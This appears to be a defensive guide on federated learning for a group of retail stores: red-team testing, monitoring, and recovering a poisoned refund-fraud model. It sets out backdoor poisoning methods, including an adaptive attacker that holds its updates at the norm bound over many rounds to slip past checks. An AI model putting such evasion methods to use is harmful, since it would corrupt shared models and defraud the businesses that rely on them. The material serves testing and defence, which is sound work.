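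Hiding updates from the coordinator makes sense if the law or a contract bars it from seeing data that an update could reveal, or if it competes with the nodes. Even then, the group should first consider appointing an independent company as coordinator or using an enclave, because both preserve all the checks on individual updates. If neither is acceptable, the group should use secure aggregation with norm proofs, preferably in a form that can remove a bad update without stopping the round.

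A group should not use secure aggregation without such proofs if anyone outside its control can edit a node's update, because nothing would prevent model replacement or show which store was responsible.

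## Testing the defence and recovering from a poisoned round

A group has to attack its own system to find out whether its norm bound, checks and aggregation rule work together. It should do this on a copy that runs the same software and settings, replays last year's records at all 20 nodes, and has no connection to the model the stores use.

The group should first confirm that its software contains a defence. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 platforms and simulators, and only three offer an aggregation rule that resists poisoning, such as Krum. A group that uses one of the other 11 may well be running a plain average unless its own engineers have added a defence.

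### Five tests, with one node and with several

| Test | One node | Several nodes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Train with the defence on, then off | Not applicable |
| Faulty node | A store reports sales in cents | A bad software release does this at five stores |
| Data poisoning | A store relabels all its gift-card frauds as genuine | Four stores with one owner do this |
| Oversized update | A store multiplies a backdoored update by 20 | Four stores each multiply theirs by 5 |
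| Adaptive attacker | A store sends a backdoored update of norm 2 in every round | Four stores do this |

The group should first run every attack with the defence off. If an attack fails against a plain average, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats software bugs, noisy labels and unreliable participants as failures separate from attacks. Most groups will probably encounter one of these faults long before an attack, so the second test deserves as much attention as the last.

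The adaptive attacker takes the most work to simulate. It knows that the bound is 2, sends updates of exactly that norm, and keeps them close enough to the trusted direction to pass the other checks. Since such an attack can take 50 rounds or more, a test that stops after ten would make almost any defence look good. A reasonable test runs for a hundred rounds, starting from a mature model. The group should try one backdoor on refunds that several stores record and another on refunds that no other store has, such as those for the discontinued kettle.

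### What to measure

To calculate the attack success rate, *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) leaves out test inputs whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants. For a refund backdoor, this means counting only fraudulent refunds, since approving a genuine one is correct. The clean model in the running example misses 20% of frauds, so the attack success rate is about 20% before any attack, and the useful figure is the increase over that baseline.

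The group should measure the attack's success in every round, because a refund fraudster can make money even if the attack works for only a week. *Unveiling the Security Risks* found that success in the final round is not enough to judge an attack, because some attacks come and go or visibly damage ordinary accuracy.

Measuring recall for each type of fraud and forecast error for each store reveals damage that an overall average would hide. The group also needs to know what share of each store's honest updates the coordinator clips or refuses. If the bound is set at the 90th percentile of honest norms, the coordinator clips about two of 20 updates per round. This is harmless if the two stores change from week to week, but it is a problem if the coordinator always clips the ski shop and the flagship.

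### How little a clean result proves

Suppose the adaptive attacker fails in all of 20 independent runs. If its true chance of success per run is $p$, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

At 95% confidence, the attack could still succeed about 14% of the time.

| Runs, all without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
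|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the attack succeeds in one of the 20 runs, the limit rises to about 22%.

A run here means a complete simulated attack with fresh random choices. Testing one finished model on 1,000 refunds measures that model precisely but still counts as one run.

If each of the 20 stores plays the attacker once, the 14% bound applies only to the average over all stores. For any particular store, one clean run is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 95%. The group should give extra runs to the stores it is most worried about, such as those whose owners administer their own servers.

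None of these limits covers an attack that nobody tried.

### Errors to look for in published tests

A vendor or consultant may offer published results instead of new tests. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers from leading venues and found that many tested defences under easy conditions. About 30% used only the MNIST handwritten digits, which are hard to poison, and 40% used simple attacks, which often aren't designed to evade the defence.

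Another common error is to assume an unrealistic share of attackers. *Unveiling the Security Risks* criticises tests that assume 20% to 50% of nodes are malicious. When a coordinator samples ten of 100 phones, an attacker would have to control 71 of them to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. This criticism applies only partly to a store group, where every node takes part and a franchisee with four of 20 stores controls 20% of the nodes. The relevant share is the one in the group's own threat model.

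Many tests also give every node similar data. This helps any defence that looks for unusual updates, and it hides the harm to honest stores with unusual data. An auditor should give such a result little weight unless the group's stores have equally similar data.

### Acceptance criteria for an auditor

The group should write down its limits before it runs the tests, because it will be tempted to loosen them afterwards. With illustrative limits, an auditor could pass the system if it meets all of these conditions:

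1. The live coordinator runs the same version and settings as the tested copy, and it refuses an oversized update from a test node that the auditor controls.
2. Without an attack, no store's error is more than 5% higher than with the defence off.
3. The coordinator clips no honest store in more than 30% of rounds and refuses none more than twice a year.
4. The coordinator stops every faulty or oversized update in the round in which it arrives, and the log names the store.
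5. Data poisoning at one store lowers recall by less than 20 percentage points for every type of fraud. With 30 test cases per type, smaller drops are hard to detect.
6. The adaptive attacker fails in all of 59 runs with one node and all of 20 with four. It succeeds if approvals of its chosen frauds rise by more than 10 points in any round.
7. In a drill, staff restore an earlier model within an hour and correctly identify the last one from before the simulated attack.

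A system that relies on a norm bound alone would probably fail the sixth condition, since one attacker among 20 nodes defeated the bound in *Hammer and Anvil*. If it does, the group has to add another defence or limit the loss outside the model, for example by having a person approve refunds above a certain amount. It should not drop the kettle from the test without reporting the change.

### What to log and which signs to watch for

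For every round, the coordinator should keep:

- the shared model, its fingerprint and the settings in force
- each node's norm before clipping, weight, check results and software version
- the decision on each update and the reason for it
- test results by store and by type of fraud
- the updates themselves, in encrypted form.

An update with a million parameters takes about 4 MB, so a year of weekly updates from 20 nodes takes only about 4.2 GB. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief could use stored updates to reconstruct a store's records. The group therefore needs a deletion date that leaves enough time to investigate.

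Poisoning can show up as a drop in recall for one type of fraud, as forecasts that are wrong in the same direction at many stores, or as one node's update norms staying at the bound while the others' shrink. Another sign is a node whose updates keep pointing the same way, since a slow attacker needs small changes to accumulate. The norm of the sum of a node's stored updates measures this. Twelve updates of norm 2 have a sum of norm 24 if they all point the same way, but only $2\sqrt{12}$, about 6.9, if they are at right angles to one another. An honest store with unusual data, such as a ski shop, may also have a high value, so a high value is a reason to investigate the store, not proof of poisoning.

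### Releasing a new model to a few stores first

The coordinator has to send the latest shared model to every node for the next round of training, but the tills can keep using the last approved model while two or three stores try the new one for a week. The franchisor should choose these stores, and they should not all have the same owner.

A small trial quickly reveals a faulty model, a biased forecast or a rise in blocked genuine refunds, but it is much worse at revealing missed fraud. The running example has 100,000 refunds and 200 frauds a month, so two stores would have about five frauds in a week. If recall fell from 80% to 60%, they would miss about two of the five instead of one.

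The group can learn more from the same week by running the new model silently at all 20 stores and comparing its decisions with the old model's. If the two disagree on 0.5% of about 23,000 weekly refunds, staff would have roughly 115 cases to review. A fraudster could still wait for the full release before using the backdoor, so the group also needs tests on altered frauds.

### The response, in order

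Raj P V and colleagues count recovery as part of robustness, and a group should have its steps ready before it needs them:

1. **Stop the release.** Pause training as well, and preserve the logs and saved models.
2. **Restore a saved model.** Choose one from well before the first suspicious sign. If it is badly out of date, add temporary rules, such as manual approval of the affected refunds.
3. **Isolate the node.** Revoke its signing key and keep its disk for examination. Do the same for other nodes with the same owner or administrator until someone has checked them. The stores can keep trading with the restored model.
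4. **Find the first bad round.** Test every saved model on the suspected backdoor, and compare the results with the node's update history and its server's software records. Use the earliest date that any of them supports.
5. **Rebuild without the node.** Start from the last clean model and repeat the later rounds with the remaining nodes.
6. **Readmit the node under conditions.** The group should know the cause, reinstall the machine and issue a new key. For the next ten rounds, the node trains with a weight of zero while the coordinator checks its updates. After that, it returns to normal weight.

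With weekly training, those ten rounds take about ten weeks. One or two clean rounds could be enough for a store with a simple software fault. The contract governs how to deal with a franchisee who cheated.

An attacker may also try to trigger this procedure repeatedly, because a group that keeps rebuilding never finishes training. Romandini and colleagues limit how often recovery can run. A store group could restore a saved model at any time but require a named person to approve each rebuild.

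### A bad node found 12 rounds late

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the 20-node group trains weekly and has completed 52 rounds. Malware infects one store's server just before round 41. From then on, the store sends a backdoored update of norm 2 every week, and each one moves the shared model by 0.1. The backdoor needs a total shift of 1 to work, and honest training doesn't undo any of the shift. After round 52, the finance department notices a cluster of odd refunds.

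| Model saved after round | Attacker's total shift | Result of testing the backdoor | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or earlier | 0 | No effect | Yes |
| 41 to 45 | 0.1 to 0.5 | No effect | No |
| 46 to 49 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Works on some refunds | No |
| 50 to 52 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Works | No |

The models from rounds 41 to 45 are dangerous because they pass the test. A group relying on this test alone would restore model 45, which already contains half of the backdoor. If another compromised node remained, it would need only five more rounds to complete the backdoor. Even if later honest training undid 3% of the remaining shift per round, halving the shift would take 23 rounds.

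The other records help date the compromise. In this example, the norms of the store's updates stand out from round 43 onward, but its server's software records show an unknown program from the week of round 41, so model 40 is the newest usable one. If the date were uncertain by two weeks, model 38 would be safer, but using it would mean repeating two more rounds.

A group that kept only its ten most recent models would have models 43 to 52, none of them usable. Saved models have to go back further than the longest delay before someone notices an attack. Keeping all of them for a year takes about 200 MB here.

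The 19 remaining stores start from model 40 and repeat rounds 41 to 52 on the records from those weeks. If a round takes an hour, this takes 12 hours, compared with 52 for retraining from the beginning. Repeating the rounds works only if the stores have kept those records.

The coordinator can't skip the training by adding the saved honest updates to model 40, because the stores computed those updates on a poisoned model. The updates partly correct errors that model 40 doesn't have. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt models from saved updates alone, the models did little better than random guessing.

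### FedRecover: estimating most of the updates

Cao and colleagues point out that a coordinator often doesn't know when an attack began and so can't tell which saved model is clean. Their method, FedRecover, starts again from the initial model but asks the nodes to train in only some of the rounds. In the others, the coordinator estimates what each remaining node would have sent:

$$\hat{g}_t = \bar{g}_t + H_t\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

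Here $\bar{g}_t$ is the node's saved update from round $t$, $\bar{w}_t$ is the original shared model and $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered one. The matrix $H_t$ describes how the node's update changes when the model changes. The coordinator approximates the effect of $H_t$ from earlier rounds in which the node actually trained.

Because errors in the estimated updates build up, the nodes actually train in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. A node also trains whenever its estimated update contains an abnormally large entry. On the Purchase shopping records, skipping the training in the last five rounds raised the error from 13% to 18%.

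In a test with 2,000 rounds, this schedule needs about 222 real rounds, which matches the 88% saving Cao and colleagues report. The saving is smaller when training is short. For the 52 rounds in the timeline, the same schedule needs 27 real rounds, more than twice as many as going back to model 40 requires.

FedRecover was about as accurate as full retraining even when the coordinator had failed to identify some attackers. The exception was when the coordinator used a plain average and missed at least 40% of the attackers. Cao and colleagues leave open how well it would work against an attacker who plans for training, detection and recovery together.

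### Rebuilding ten rounds at a time

Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, apply the same estimate to windows of ten rounds. Their coordinator predicts each node's update from its earlier ones, much as FLDetector does. At the end of a window, it groups the nodes by how far their updates were from the predictions. If it finds two groups, it excludes the group with the larger prediction errors and rebuilds that window without that group's updates.

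The nodes actually train in the first two and last two rounds of a window and in every third round between them. With these settings, they train in six rounds out of ten, so the method can save at most 40% of their work. The reported savings of 11% to 38% are within this limit. Computing time fell by 20% to 74%, at most a fourfold improvement, but the abstract claims at least a twentyfold one. Shaaban and colleagues tested recovery only on images of digits and clothing.

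This design does not undo poisoning that an earlier check missed. If the attacker passes the check for rounds 41 to 50 and fails the next one, the coordinator rebuilds only the later window, starting from a model that still includes the ten bad rounds.

### FAUN and FedUP: repairing the poisoned model

Some newer methods keep the poisoned model and try to remove the attacker's contribution. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose one called FAUN:

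1. The coordinator averages the bad node's last ten updates.
2. It adjusts this average, using a small clean dataset, to make it as harmful as possible.
3. For ten rounds, it subtracts the result from the shared model while the honest nodes keep training.
4. The honest nodes then train normally for another 40 rounds.

Their main test had 20 nodes, six of them malicious, and used handwritten digits with similar data at every node. It therefore has two of the flaws described above. The table shows the results after recovery. Membership guesses are attempts to tell whether a record belonged to the removed nodes' data, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The membership results come from a separate test with an untargeted attack. FedEraser combines the norms of saved updates with directions from new training, and Crab does this for selected rounds only.

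| Method | Seconds | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 406 | 0.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |
| FAUN | 124 | 0.5% | 97.3% | 51.9% |
| Crab | 338 | 0.8% | 93.7% | 57.9% |
| FedEraser | 490 | 1.1% | 91.8% | 69.3% |
| FedRecover | 744 | 0.5% | 90.4% | 58.2% |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining because it reduces the nodes' work by giving more to the coordinator. It was also less accurate in Zhao's test than in its original tests, probably because Zhao's nodes went through their data five times per round, while FedRecover's formula assumes a single training step. Stores also normally take many steps per round, so they could have the same problem.

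FAUN looks much better, but its published formulas may contain a sign error. The step that should remove the poison moves the model to the point where, according to the previous formula, the error on clean data is highest. Anyone who implements FAUN should check the sign in a test before using it on a real model.

FedUP compares honest and malicious updates from the last round only, and sets to zero the large parameters on which they differ most. It needs very little storage and only a few more rounds of training. However, if an attacker planted a backdoor and then behaved honestly in the last round, this comparison might not reveal it.

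For a group of 20 stores, repeating the bad rounds with real training is usually the best choice. These faster methods mainly reduce the work for phones and other weak devices, but a store server can train overnight. If nobody can identify the first bad round, full retraining takes 52 hours in this example, which is still practical. FAUN could be a stopgap when the old records are gone.

### Traces that can remain

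A repaired model can keep some of the poison. On news articles, FAUN cut a backdoor's success rate from 44% to 2.7%, but full retraining cut it to 0.7%. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of such repairs varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method it tested on images lost accuracy when the number of poisoned examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Full retraining can also fail to remove a backdoor. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that if some poisoned data remain unidentified, the new model learns the backdoor again. Their work concerns ordinary training, but a store group faces the same problem. If a fraud ring planted misleading refunds at six stores and the group removed only one store's data, 52 hours of retraining would bring the backdoor back.

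Before rebuilding, the group should therefore search every store's records for the suspicious pattern. Afterwards, it should test the rebuilt model on the attacker's refunds and compare its scores with those of model 40. It should also simulate the same attack on both models. If the backdoor takes hold in fewer rounds on the rebuilt model than on model 40, some of the poison is probably still there, even if the rebuilt model gives the right answers.
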